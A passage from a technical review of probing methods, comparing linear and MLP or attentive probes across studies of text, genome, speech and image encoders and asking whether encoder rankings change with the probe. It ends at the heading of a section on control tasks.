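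Eger and colleagues ran four classifiers on every encoder and task. Two were logistic regression and an MLP with at most 200 hidden units, which they tuned much as Conneau and colleagues had. The third was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees that each sort examples by comparing single coordinates with thresholds. The fourth was naive Bayes, which estimates each coordinate's distribution within each class and assumes that the coordinates are independent. Eger and colleagues trained each classifier on 2,000, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000, 30,000 and 100,000 examples and tested it on 10,000.

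To compare, say, an MLP trained on 10,000 examples with logistic regression trained on 30,000, they took the seven encoder scores that each produced on a task and computed the Pearson correlation *r* between the two lists. They then averaged over the nine tasks:

similarity = (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*₉) / 9

They repeated this for every combination of training sizes, which gives 36 similarities for each pair of classifiers. The table shows the average and the lowest.

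| Classifiers compared | Average similarity | Lowest similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression and MLP | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Logistic regression and random forest | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| MLP and random forest | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Random forest and naive Bayes | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| MLP and naive Bayes | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Logistic regression and naive Bayes | 0.20 | −0.06 |

Logistic regression and the MLP agree more closely than any other pair of classifiers. Naive Bayes is at least as simple as logistic regression, yet it disagrees with logistic regression far more than the MLP does. The survey's claim may therefore hold for a linear probe and an MLP but not for classifiers in general.

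The figure of 0.79 reflects differences in training size as well as the change from logistic regression to an MLP, because most of the 36 combinations vary both. When Eger and colleagues varied only the training size, the average correlation was 0.81 for logistic regression (minimum 0.50) and 0.84 for the MLP (minimum 0.42). Changing both the classifier and the size therefore reduced agreement only slightly more than changing the size alone. Most of the disagreement between logistic regression and the MLP seems to come from differences in the amount of training data.

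These are Pearson correlations, which measure how closely the two lists of scores follow a straight line, not whether they rank the encoders in the same order. The correlation stays at 1 if the MLP doubles every gap between encoders, and it can be high even when two encoders with close scores swap places. Eger and colleagues also set a correlation to zero if its p-value was above 0.2. With seven encoders, every correlation between about −0.55 and 0.55 becomes zero. An average of 0.79 could therefore come from eight tasks with correlations near 0.89 and one set to zero.

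Eger and colleagues deliberately mixed recent encoders with weak baselines, and they warn that the correlations may depend heavily on this choice of encoders. A single very weak encoder can raise a correlation, as NLI did for the odd man out task in Conneau and colleagues' scores.

Eger and colleagues then looked for the combination of classifier and training size whose rankings were most typical. For each task, they found the consensus ranking of the seven encoders, the one that agreed best, on average, with the rankings from all 24 combinations. They scored each combination by adding up the Spearman correlations between its rankings and the consensus rankings over the nine tasks, ignoring correlations below 0.75, so the maximum score is 9. Logistic regression with 10,000 examples scored highest (7.6), followed by logistic regression with 20,000 (7.3), the random forest with 100,000 (7.2),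 and the MLP with 20,000 or 30,000 (both 7.0).

A high score means only that a combination's ranking agrees with the majority, which could be wrong. Eger and colleagues warn against mistaking their "region of stability" for a "region of truth". Half of the 24 rankings come from logistic regression and the MLP, so the consensus is probably biased towards whatever the two have in common. If an encoder stored a property in a form that few of the classifiers could detect, it would rank too low in the consensus, and a classifier that could detect the property would look unstable.

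The result for training size has a similar weakness. Across the four classifiers, rankings from 2,000 and 100,000 examples agreed least with those from other sizes, while rankings from 10,000 and 20,000 agreed most. But 2,000 and 100,000 were the smallest and largest sizes tested, so they had close neighbours on only one side. If the tests had continued up to a million examples, rankings from 100,000 might have looked more stable. The finding is therefore a weak reason to distrust Conneau and colleagues' scores, which come from 100,000 examples.

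For Turkish, Russian and Georgian, Eger and colleagues used logistic regression with roughly 10,000 examples. On most tasks, the seven encoders' scores in these languages did not correlate significantly with their scores in English. Changing the language altered the comparison between encoders more than replacing logistic regression with an MLP did in English. The datasets also differ in size and class balance, so language may not be the only cause.

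### Morphology in 42 languages

The comparison with the most tasks is in *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models* by Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues (2023), who built 247 tasks in 42 languages. In each task, the probe must identify the case, gender, number or tense of one word in a sentence. For example, it must label "read" as past in "I read your letter yesterday". Each task has 2,000 sentences for training, 200 for tuning and 200 for testing, and no target word appears in more than one of these sets.

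Acs and colleagues probed two multilingual encoders, mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa. Their usual probe learns how much weight to give each of the encoder's 13 layers, adds up the weighted vectors, and passes the result to an MLP with 50 hidden units. They compared it with four alternatives: an MLP with 100 hidden units, an MLP with two hidden layers, a linear probe with no hidden layer, and the usual probe without its ReLU. This last version is also linear, but it has as many weights as the usual probe, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the ReLU.

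Averaged over the 247 tasks, every alternative probe scored within 0.25 points of the usual one. mBERT averaged 90.4% and XLM-RoBERTa 91.8%. If each encoder's average changes by less than 0.25 points, the 1.4-point gap between them changes by less than half a point, so XLM-RoBERTa keeps its lead under all five probes.

The limit applies only to the average. An MLP might help on some tasks and hurt on others, and the average would not show either effect. Results on single tasks would be too imprecise to settle this. With 200 test sentences, each sentence changes accuracy by half a point, and an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about 2.1 points. The study also compares only two pretrained encoders, so it cannot show whether a ranking of more encoders would stay the same with a different probe.

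The tasks Acs and colleagues used may also give a deeper probe little room to improve on a simple one. Many languages mark number or tense in the form of the word, and 60% of the tasks have only two classes. Conneau and colleagues saw their largest gains on tree depth, which depends on the structure of a whole sentence, and they used 50 times as much training data. Either difference could explain why Acs and colleagues found almost no gain.

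### Checks on large language models

Recent work on large language models usually compares probes in a paragraph or an appendix, after the researchers have already chosen a linear probe. These comparisons are useful, but the researchers had little reason to look for settings where the probes disagree, and they often report only a summary.

Yang and colleagues, whose footnote on MLP probes was mentioned in the opening section, give a little more detail in an appendix. They gave models a written description of someone turning on the spot in a room, then probed each layer for the size and direction of each turn and the direction the person ended up facing. The text states each turn outright, and linear probes identified it with over 99% accuracy in most layers. The final orientation is harder because the model must add up the turns. On this task, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model trained on images as well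 as text, outscored LLaMA2-7B. Qwen's accuracy rose until layer 20, then fell until the last layer, 28.

According to the appendix, MLP probes raised both models' accuracy, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B stayed ahead and its scores still rose and fell at the same layers. Yang and colleagues do not report the MLP's size or scores, so it is unclear whether the gap between the models grew or shrank. The unchanged order is also weak evidence, because two models can be ranked in only two ways.

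The unchanged pattern across 28 layers is harder to attribute to luck, but comparing layers is an easier test than comparing models. Each layer in these networks adds its result to the previous layer's vector, so neighbouring layers hold similar vectors of the same size, and a deeper probe is likely to gain about as much on one as on the next. Two models can differ in vector size, training data and the way they arrange information, so their probe gains can differ for more reasons.

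In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) tested whether a probe can use a language model's vectors to tell correct answers to medical exam questions from incorrect ones. They took 500 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, and had a language model rewrite them in four styles: a textbook, a patient's question, a clinical note and casual internet writing. They trained the probes on 400 of the questions in textbook style and tested them on the other 100 in all four styles. They used four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

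Their measure is AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5. On the held-out questions, an MLP with 128 hidden units beat logistic regression by 0.037 on average. An earlier version of the test, which used more rewritten examples but included questions the probes had trained on, gives results by style:

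| Style of the test questions | Logistic regression | MLP | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.780 | 0.807 | +0.027 |
| Patient | 0.755 | 0.766 | +0.011 |
| Clinical note | 0.704 | 0.743 | +0.039 |
| Casual | 0.723 | 0.738 | +0.015 |

Mishra and colleagues conclude that the MLP extracts "no meaningful additional signal", mainly because the confidence intervals of the two probes overlapped in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and style. But the intervals for the textbook questions extend about 0.06 to either side, so they would usually overlap even if the MLP had a true gain of 0.037. Mishra and colleagues note elsewhere that overlapping intervals do not show that two conditions are equal. They also compare the probes at the layer where logistic regression did best, which may not be the best layer for the MLP.

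A gain of 0.037 is small compared with the linear probe's improvement over guessing, but not compared with the differences between models. Under logistic regression, the four models scored between 0.733 and 0.802 on textbook questions, a spread of 0.069. If the gain differs from model to model, it could change their ranking. The results by style are averages over the four models, so they cannot show whether the ranking changed.

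The MLP kept its advantage when the style changed, and its largest gain was on clinical notes, where logistic regression did worst. A simpler probe than logistic regression also did well there, beating it by 0.070 on clinical notes from held-out questions. This probe averages the vectors of the correct answers and those of the incorrect answers separately, then scores a new vector by its position along the line between the two averages. Since both the simpler and the more complex probe did better than logistic regression on unfamiliar text, its poor results there do not show that the information is non-linear. Mishra and colleagues suspect that logistic regression had fit textbook style too closely.

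These 16 comparisons involve only changes of style. When Mishra and colleagues applied the logistic regression probe to two other collections of medical questions, its AUROC fell by 0.12 on one and 0.21 on the other. An MLP's small advantage on familiar questions is therefore not evidence of how it would do on a different exam. Either probe could also be using answer length, since correct answers tend to be longer among the rewritten answers. A classifier given only the word count scores between 0.60 and 0.77.

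*When VLMs Destroy What They Know* shows that the choice of vector can matter more than the choice of probe. It examines CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, by training a linear probe to identify a spatial relation, such as "on", from caption vectors. The test then changes only that relation, for example to "beneath". The score is how often the probe gives the new relation, minus the rate expected from guessing among 16 relations. The probe scored 0.07 on CLIP's vector for the whole caption, 0.37 on plain word counts, and 0.93 on the vectors of the relation word itself. The gap between 0.07 and 0.93 is far larger than any difference between linear and MLP probes in this section.

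An MLP did worse than logistic regression on these word counts, but its score of 0.218 is still more than three times the linear probe's score on CLIP's whole-caption vector. In this comparison, the word counts therefore beat CLIP's caption vector whichever of the two classifiers is applied to the counts.

### How training-set size affects the gain

An MLP usually has more weights to fit than a linear probe, so it should need more examples before it can do better. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (Kavuri, Elenjical and Varma, 2026) is an unusually clear case because it uses the same two probes on a small and a large dataset and reports every model's score with both probes.

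Kavuri and colleagues probed six language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The small dataset, Eedi, has 565 examples. Each is a wrong answer to a school mathematics question, and the probe must identify which of 23 misconceptions led to it, such as adding the denominators when adding fractions. The large dataset, MathQA, has 15,384 examples, and the probe must identify which of 25 concepts a word problem requires, such as probability or simple interest. For both datasets, they probed each model once after it had read only the question and once after it had also read an answer.

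The linear probe is logistic regression, and the MLP has one hidden layer of 128 units. For Gemma-2-2B, whose vectors have 2,304 coordinates, the linear probe for Eedi has about 53,000 weights and the MLP has about 298,000. Kavuri and colleagues trained on four-fifths of the data at a time and tested on the remaining fifth, so each probe had only about 450 Eedi training examples.

The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, with every class weighted equally. A class's F1 score combines the share of the probe's predictions of that class that are correct with the share of the class's members that the probe finds. Each score comes from the layer where that probe did best, and the arrow points from the linear probe's score to the MLP's.

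| Model | Eedi, question and answer | Eedi, question only | MathQA, question and answer | MathQA, question only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.371 → 0.359 | 0.351 → 0.334 | 0.734 → 0.761 | 0.786 → 0.807 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.349 → 0.347 | 0.348 → 0.341 | 0.729 → 0.761 | 0.781 → 0.798 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.360 → 0.340 | 0.344 → 0.325 | 0.741 → 0.766 | 0.771 → 0.800 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.330 → 0.342 | 0.327 → 0.305 | 0.763 → 0.784 | 0.789 → 0.807 |
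| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.342 → 0.318 | 0.308 → 0.292 | 0.734 → 0.761 | 0.788 → 0.805 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.389 → 0.366 | 0.346 → 0.341 | 0.755 → 0.774 | 0.797 → 0.804 |

On Eedi, the MLP scored lower in 11 of 12 comparisons, and 0.013 lower on average across all 12. On MathQA, it scored higher in all 12, by an average of 0.022. Kavuri and colleagues think the Eedi result suggests that the information about misconceptions is linearly accessible, but they acknowledge that the MLP may have overfitted. The MathQA result makes overfitting more plausible, since the same MLP scored higher when it had more data.

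Eedi and MathQA differ in more than size. Identifying a problem's topic, as in MathQA, is easier than identifying a student's misconception, as in Eedi. Kavuri and colleagues also tested the Eedi probes, but not the MathQA probes, on mathematical topics missing from the training data. When the probe's input is only the question, MathQA has just 3,846 distinct vectors, because each question appears four times, once per wrong answer, with the same concept label. Training the MLP on 565 random MathQA examples would separate the effect of size from the effect of the task.

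Spearman's correlation between the six models' rankings under the linear and MLP probes, calculated from the published scores, is 0.71 on Eedi with the answer and 0.81 without it. On MathQA, it is 0.95 with the answer and only 0.49 without it. The lowest agreement is therefore on the larger dataset, where the MLP outscored the linear probe in every comparison. On MathQA without the answer, Gemma-2-9B ranks first under the linear probe but fourth under the MLP because it gained least (0.007), while Qwen2.5-3B, the weakest under the linear probe, gained most (0.029). The spread between the best and worst models shrinks from 0.026 under the linear probe to 0.009 under the MLP.

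Most of this reordering is probably noise. On MathQA, scores for the concept task varied between test portions with a standard deviation of up to 0.053, which is larger than the spread between models with either the linear probe (0.026) or the MLP (0.009). Neither probe can reliably rank models this close. Still, the deeper probe can narrow the gaps between encoders, whereas on tree depth and coordination inversion it widened the gap between the French encoder and the untrained one.

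Kavuri and colleagues' main claim is that linear probes can detect the misconception at an earlier layer than they can detect whether an answer is correct. They compare linear probes with MLPs only on the best score for misconceptions and concepts, so they do not test whether this order would be the same with a deeper probe.

The next table orders the average gains by number of training examples and includes the tree depth result of Conneau and colleagues for comparison. The scores use different measures, so only the signs and rough sizes of the gains are comparable.

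| Study and task | Training examples | Average per class | Average gain from the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kavuri and colleagues, misconceptions | about 450 | about 20 | −0.013 macro-F1 |
| Mishra and colleagues, medical answers | 800 | 400 | +0.037 AUROC |
| Acs and colleagues, morphology | 2,000 | 1,000 or fewer | within 0.25 points of zero |
| Kavuri and colleagues, concepts | about 12,300 | about 490 | +0.022 macro-F1 |
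| Conneau and colleagues, tree depth | 100,000 | about 12,500 | +4.6 points |

Deeper probes clearly lowered scores only on the smallest dataset and raised them most on the largest, but dataset size does not predict the results in between. Mishra and colleagues' MLP gained with only 800 examples. Their task has two classes, so the MLP had 400 examples of each, compared with about 20 per misconception. They also stopped training once the MLP stopped improving on held-out examples, which limits overfitting, while Kavuri and colleagues always made 20 passes through the data. Acs and colleagues' MLPs gained almost nothing despite having more examples than Mishra and colleagues' MLP, perhaps because a linear probe could already extract most of the information in the vectors.

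Of the studies here, only Eger and colleagues varied the training size for several classifiers on the same tasks. They report correlations instead of gains, but the correlations suggest that part of the disagreement between classifiers comes from a lack of data. The random forest began to agree acceptably with logistic regression at 10,000 examples, while naive Bayes did so only at 100,000. Acs and colleagues also reduced their training data, in steps down to 100 sentences. Accuracy fell for both XLM-RoBERTa and mBERT, but XLM-RoBERTa stayed slightly ahead at every size.

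If an MLP trained on a few hundred examples fails to beat a linear probe, that is poor evidence that the property is linearly encoded, because the MLP may need more data. Researchers can check this by training both probes on increasing shares of the data. If the MLP's score is still catching up to the linear probe's when all the data are used, it is too early to tell which probe can extract more.

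## Comparisons on image, speech and genome models

Outside text, researchers often use probes to rank encoders rather than to study what the encoders have learned. In a benchmark, they train the same kind of probe on many frozen encoders and publish the scores. Developers use the ranking to choose an encoder for a product or to decide how to train the next one. If the ranking depends on the probe, they may choose a worse encoder or training method.

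Results from a set of genome models fit the claim that a deeper probe leaves trends unchanged well. Results from speech and image models fit it less well, but researchers usually changed more than the probe's depth in those comparisons. Image and sound encoders produce many vectors per input, and with learned pooling the probe learns how much weight to give each one instead of taking a plain average. This changes the vector being classified, whereas adding a hidden layer changes only how the probe processes that vector. Fine-tuning changes the encoder's weights, so the resulting score no longer describes the frozen encoder.

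### Genome models

Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov (2026), in *GENEB*, ranked 40 encoders trained on DNA or related biological data on 100 tasks, such as telling whether a stretch of DNA codes for a protein. Their usual probe is logistic regression on the average of a sequence's vectors. To test whether the ranking depends on the probe, they trained an MLP with 256 hidden units on the same averaged vectors, using 11 of the encoders and one task from each of 13 categories.

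They score probes by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). For two classes, it is:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN count the positive and negative examples the probe gets right. FP counts the negatives it labels positive, and FN counts the positives it labels negative. The result is 1 for a perfect probe, about 0 for guessing and −1 for a probe that is always wrong. Always predicting the more common class can give high accuracy, but it doesn't raise this score.

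The MLP raised the average MCC by only 0.011, and Spearman's correlation between the two rankings of average scores is 0.973. HyenaDNA, the only one of the 11 encoders that is not a transformer, had the largest gain and accounts for nearly half of the total. It rose from 0.427 to 0.479 and passed GROVER, which rose from 0.466 to 0.477, although Ledneva and colleagues write that HyenaDNA kept its rank. Two other pairs of adjacent encoders also swapped ranks, including the second and third.

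The rankings agree less well on individual tasks. The median correlation is 0.855, and two tasks reach 0.982. The only negative correlation is −0.082, on a regulatory DNA task, which Ledneva and colleagues attribute to scores so close together that noise determines the order. One promoter task has a correlation of only 0.391, which could easily arise by chance with 11 encoders, so two of the 13 tasks give little evidence that the probes agree.

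In a second experiment, Ledneva and colleagues kept logistic regression as the probe and varied only its regularization, the penalty on large weights, over five settings. With all the training data, correlations between the resulting encoder rankings ranged from 0.436 to 0.955, with a mean of 0.766. Changing this one setting could therefore reorder the encoders far more than adding a hidden layer did.

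Some of the MLP's gain may also come from regularization. HyenaDNA's linear score reached 0.462 at its best setting, which would reduce the MLP's gain from 0.052 to about 0.017. LucaOne's best linear score, 0.614, is higher than its MLP score of 0.600. Picking the best settings in hindsight favours the linear probe, but these results show why researchers should tune both probes before interpreting the difference.

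### Speech models

In *Speech Self-Supervised Representations Benchmarking*, Zaiem, Kemiche and colleagues (2023) compared nine encoders trained on unlabelled recordings. Eight are the Base and Large versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, WavLM and data2vec, and the ninth is DistilHuBERT, a smaller copy of HuBERT Base. For each task, they first used a probe like the one in SUPERB, a leading speech benchmark, and then a different one. Each probe, which speech researchers call a "probing head", takes a weighted sum of the encoder's layers as input, with weights learned for each task.

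| Task | SUPERB-style probe → alternative | Probe weights (Base encoders) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, LibriSpeech | LSTM → Conformer | 39.9M → 11.2M | 0.97 |
| Speech recognition, Buckeye | LSTM → ContextNet | 39.9M → 32.4M | 0.56 |
| Speech recognition, Welsh | LSTM → two-layer network | 40.3M → 1.9M | 0.62 |
| Speech recognition, Basque | LSTM → two-layer network | 40.3M → 1.9M | 0.15 |
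| Speaker verification | X-vector → ECAPA-TDNN | 7.0M → 9.2M | 0.75 |
| Emotion recognition | average and linear → ECAPA-TDNN | 13,800 → 7.3M | 0.22 |
| Intent classification | average and linear → LSTM and linear | 3,100 → 42M | 0.66 |

The paper gives 0.34 for emotion recognition, but the published scores yield a Spearman correlation of 0.22 and a Pearson correlation of 0.34, so the two were probably swapped.

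The original probe is linear only in the last two tasks. In the others, one sizeable network replaces another, and in speech recognition the replacement is smaller. The largest reversal is in Basque, where wav2vec 2.0 Large had the lowest word error rate with the LSTM (38.0%) and the highest with the two-layer network (78.5%). This is evidence that the choice of probe affects how models compare, but not that making the probe deeper does.

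On emotion recognition, the ranking changed substantially when the linear probe was replaced with ECAPA-TDNN, a network that combines convolutions with attention. HuBERT Base rose from fourth to first (67.5% to 78.2%), while wav2vec 2.0 Large fell from third to last (69.3% to 68.4%). All four Large encoders beat their Base versions with the linear probe, but only WavLM Large did with ECAPA-TDNN. On intent classification, the average difference between Large and Base shrank from 14.2 points to 3.3. Someone who relied on the linear scores would have chosen encoders three times the size for little or no benefit under the larger probes.

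On the emotion task, ECAPA-TDNN outperformed the linear probe mostly because it could use layers that the linear probe could not, and less because of its depth. Zaiem and colleagues retrained both probes for four encoders with the layer weights held fixed. The linear probe averaged 67.5%. ECAPA-TDNN averaged 68.6% with the linear probe's mixture of layers and about 73.4% with its own, which drew more on lower layers. The linear probe did not improve when it used ECAPA-TDNN's mixture.

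Zaiem and colleagues argue that benchmarks should adopt larger probes. In their tests, larger probes scored higher, made smaller encoders competitive, and did better on unfamiliar recordings. On a non-English emotion dataset, average accuracy across three encoders rose from 21.0% with small probes to 32.2% with larger ones, although guessing among the four emotions would give 25%. Zaiem and colleagues also worry that benchmarks with small probes lead developers to build needlessly large encoders.

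The argument is strong for anyone who will attach a large network to the encoder anyway, but weaker when the goal is to measure what the encoder contributes. Zaiem and colleagues also gave the same probes plain spectrograms, which record the strength of each frequency over time. The larger probe raised intent accuracy by 29.7 points on spectrograms and by an average of 16.9 points on the encoders. In speaker verification, ECAPA-TDNN on spectrograms had an error rate of 3.41%, lower than that of two of the nine encoders.

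Comparing encoders without a probe does not avoid the problem. Zaiem and colleagues also ranked the encoders, without training anything, by whether recordings of the same speaker had similar vectors. This ranking was almost uncorrelated with the ECAPA-TDNN ranking (−0.02).

*SUPERB-SG* (2022) tested a smaller change of probe, keeping the same kind for each task but roughly halving or doubling its number of weights. Across three tasks, the order of four speech encoders and a spectrogram baseline changed only twice, both times between neighbours with close scores. For example, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT swapped places in speech recognition, with error rates of 45.61% and 45.78%. Each score comes from a single run, so the swaps may be noise. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models* (2024), which covers 33 encoders, warns that ranking them requires careful statistical tests.

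LibriSpeech is the only task in the table where the ranking barely changed. Zaiem and colleagues suspect that the encoders are biased towards it because developers usually include LibriSpeech recordings in their training. The spacing of the scores also helps explain the stable ranking. With the LSTM, the four Large encoders had error rates of 3.1% to 3.7%, the four Base encoders 5.3% to 6.2%, and DistilHuBERT 14.0%. The Conformer kept these three groups in the same order. Any probe that does so will give a rank correlation of at least 0.67, even if it reverses the order within both groups of four.

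Later benchmarks therefore test more than one probe. *ML-SUPERB 2.0* (2024), a multilingual speech benchmark, added larger probes and partial fine-tuning because the choice of probe can affect rankings. *Multi-layer attentive probing improves transfer of audio representations for bioacoustics* (Miron, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) tested seven encoders on animal sounds. All seven did better when the probe read every layer instead of only the last. Replacing the average over time with learned pooling helped the six transformers but not the convolutional network, so this change of probe favoured the transformers.

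### Masked and contrastive image encoders

The best-known disagreement in vision concerns two ways of training an image encoder without labels. Contrastive methods such as MoCo v3 train the encoder to produce similar vectors for two altered copies of the same image, which leads it to summarize the whole image in one vector. A masked autoencoder (MAE) divides an image into small square patches and hides 75% of them. The encoder turns each visible patch into a vector, and a second network, the decoder, predicts the missing pixels from these vectors. This task does not reward the encoder for gathering information about the whole image into one vector.

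He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, found that MoCo v3 beat MAE under linear probing on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They then trained the last part of each encoder along with the classifier. MAE's accuracy rose from 73.5% with a linear probe to 79.1% when they trained the MLP half of the last block, and to 81.0% when they trained the whole block. MAE beat MoCo v3 whenever they trained one or more blocks, and its lead was 2.6 points with four blocks. They concluded that MAE's features are less linearly separable but are stronger non-linear features.

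He and colleagues found that the depth of MAE's decoder affected linear probing much more than full fine-tuning. With a one-block decoder, MAE scored 65.5% under linear probing and 84.8% after fine-tuning. With eight blocks, it scored 73.5% and 84.9%. They explain that the last layers of an autoencoder specialize in reconstruction. A deep decoder takes over that work. With a shallow decoder, fine-tuning can repurpose the encoder's last layers, but a linear probe uses them unchanged.

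The increase to 79.1% from training half a block does not show what an MLP would extract from the frozen summary vector. Such training resembles adding an MLP probe, and He and colleagues describe it that way, but the block is part of the encoder, starts from its pretrained weights and processes every patch separately before the classifier receives a summary.

Audio encoders can also rank differently under linear probing than after fine-tuning. *AudioMosaic* (2026) reports that BEATs, EAT and SSLAM outperform an audio version of MAE after fine-tuning, but not consistently under linear probing.

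### Learning to pool

A linear probe on an image encoder usually takes as input either the average of the patch vectors or the vector of a special class token that can gather information from all the patches. *Beyond [cls]* (2024) reports that in masked models this token fails to gather the relevant information properly, although the patch vectors contain it. Averaging can instead dilute the relevant information. For example, a bird that fills ten of 196 patches contributes about 5% of the average, and the background contributes the rest.

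An attentive probe learns which patches to use. In its simplest form, it learns one vector *u*, called a query, and computes:

*a* = softmax(*u*·*x*₁, …, *u*·*x*ₙ)

*z* = *a*₁*x*₁ + … + *a*ₙ*x*ₙ

Here *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the patch vectors. Patches that match the query get large weights in *a*, and a linear classifier then takes the weighted average *z* as input. If all the weights are equal, the probe is equivalent to an ordinary linear probe on the average patch vector. Many attentive probes have several queries, so that one can attend to the beak and another to the tail. Some also add an MLP after the pooling.

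*Context Autoencoder for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2022) reported that masked models scored much higher with attentive probes than with linear ones. *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (Bardes, Garrido and colleagues, 2024) used attentive probing as the default for frozen encoders.

*Attention, Please!* (Psomas et al., 2025) separates the effect of pooling from that of extra layers. On a base-size MAE, a linear probe on average-pooled features scored 66.7%. Pooling with a single learned query raised this to 71.8%, and the paper's own probe, which has many queries but no hidden layer, reached 75.6%. Adding a full transformer block, with its MLP, was mostly only marginally better than using simpler attentive probes.

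This weakens the conclusion that MAE's features are strong but non-linear. On a large MAE, the same probe scored 79.3% with the encoder frozen, about what He and colleagues got by training half a block. The two studies may not have used the same MAE training run, so the comparison is approximate. Still, a linear classifier seems able to read much of what a linear probe misses once the right patches have been selected.

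Learned pooling helps some encoders far more than others. In the comparison by Psomas and colleagues, it added 13.6 points to the masked model SimMIM and 24.3 to DiT, which learned to generate images, but only 0.5 to DINO, which learned by matching different views of an image. With learned pooling, the base-size MAE overtakes BYOL, and CAPI, another masked model, overtakes CLIP, changes in ranking that Psomas and colleagues emphasize. But these leads are only 0.5 and 0.2 points, and over all 19 encoders the rank correlation between the linear scores and the scores with learned pooling, calculated from the published scores, is 0.98. The linear scores range from 32.7% to 86.6%, so most encoders are too far apart for learned pooling to change their order.

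Comparing encoders of the same size, trained on the same images, is a harder test. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Lowe, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for seven large encoders trained on ImageNet and tested on both ImageNet and iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. The attentive probe includes a non-linear block as well as learned pooling. The arrow points from the linear score to the attentive one.

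| Encoder | Training | ImageNet | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimDINOv2 | several views | 81.9 → 81.6 | 69.0 → 77.1 |
| iBOT | several views | 80.3 → 79.2 | 66.5 → 74.3 |
| Bootleg | masked | 79.1 → 80.6 | 61.2 → 77.1 |
| MAE | masked | 75.5 → 79.5 | 51.8 → 76.3 |
| data2vec 2.0 | masked | 72.7 → 80.0 | 41.5 → 72.7 |
| CrossMAE | masked | 71.8 → 78.7 | 50.1 → 75.1 |
| I-JEPA | masked | 68.4 → 72.3 | 41.1 → 61.3 |

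The rank correlation is 0.75 on ImageNet and 0.76 on iNaturalist. On ImageNet, iBOT drops from second to fifth, and its 7.6-point lead over data2vec 2.0 becomes a deficit of 0.8 points. That deficit is small, but larger than sampling error would explain with 50,000 test images. On iNaturalist, iBOT's 14.7-point lead over MAE becomes a deficit of 2.0 points.

Lowe and colleagues also tested base-size versions of MAE and MoCo v3, for which He and colleagues report fine-tuning scores. Together, the two papers show how each change affects the original dispute on ImageNet.

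| Evaluation | MAE | MoCo v3 | MAE's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 67.2 | 76.2 | −9.0 |
| Attentive probe | 76.0 | 77.3 | −1.3 |
| Full fine-tuning | 83.6 | 83.2 | +0.4 |

Better pooling removes most of MoCo v3's lead, but MAE overtakes it only when training also updates the encoder. This result varies by task, and on iNaturalist the attentive probe alone moves MAE from 14.0 points behind MoCo v3 to 2.3 points ahead.

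### Why some rankings held and others moved

The rankings were most stable when the new probe used the same input in much the same way. The MLP in *GENEB* used the same averaged vectors as logistic regression, and *SUPERB-SG* changed only the size of its probes. On emotion recognition and in the image comparisons, the new probe could also use the order of sounds, other layers or individual patches. The amount of information in these sources varies between encoders, so their gains varied too. On iNaturalist, MAE gained 24.5 points and iBOT only 7.8.

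Differences in training matter for the same reason. Among the seven large image encoders, the attentive probe reversed the order of four of the 21 pairs on ImageNet, and three of those four pair a masked encoder with one trained on several views. The choice of probe can also change the order of models trained by the same method. On emotion recognition, HuBERT Large led HuBERT Base by 3.8 points with the linear probe but trailed it by 6.7 with ECAPA-TDNN.

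Encoders with close scores swap ranks more easily, and two of the three swaps in *GENEB* were between encoders no more than 0.006 apart. But even a wide lead in linear scores, such as iBOT's 14.7-point lead over MAE, does not guarantee that the ranking will hold under another probe.

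## Control experiments: how much the probe learns by itself

The tree-depth comparison used an untrained encoder to test how much of a deeper probe's gain comes from the probe itself. Hewitt and Liang instead keep the same encoder and train the same probe on random labels, which no encoder can have learned, then measure how many the probe gets right.

### Control tasks

To build a control task for part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang draw a random tag for each distinct word in the vocabulary. They then relabel the whole dataset, giving every occurrence of a word the tag they drew for it. The training and test sentences share the same draw. Here is a toy version with two sentences:

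| Sentence | Word | Real tag | Control tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs run | dogs | noun | verb |
| Dogs run | run | verb | determiner |
| The run ended | the | determiner | noun |
| The run ended | run | noun | determiner |
| The run ended | ended | verb | verb |

"Run" is a verb in one sentence and a noun in the other, but its control tag is the same in both. That tag, determiner, has no basis in English, so a probe can learn it only by recognizing the word and remembering its tag. If "walk" appears only in the test sentences, a probe may guess its real tag, because the vector for "walk" probably resembles the one for "run", but it can only guess the control tag at random. The highest possible control accuracy is therefore roughly the share of test words that also occur in training, plus lucky guesses on the rest.

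Their other task is dependency edge prediction, in which the probe must find the word that each word depends on grammatically, as "dogs" depends on "run". The number of possible answers varies with sentence length, so a fixed random answer would not work. Hewitt and Liang randomly assign each distinct word one of three rules: always pick the word itself, the first word of the sentence, or the last.

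Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that does well on both has low selectivity, and its accuracy on the real task could depend heavily on memorized words.

### What the MLP gained on ELMo

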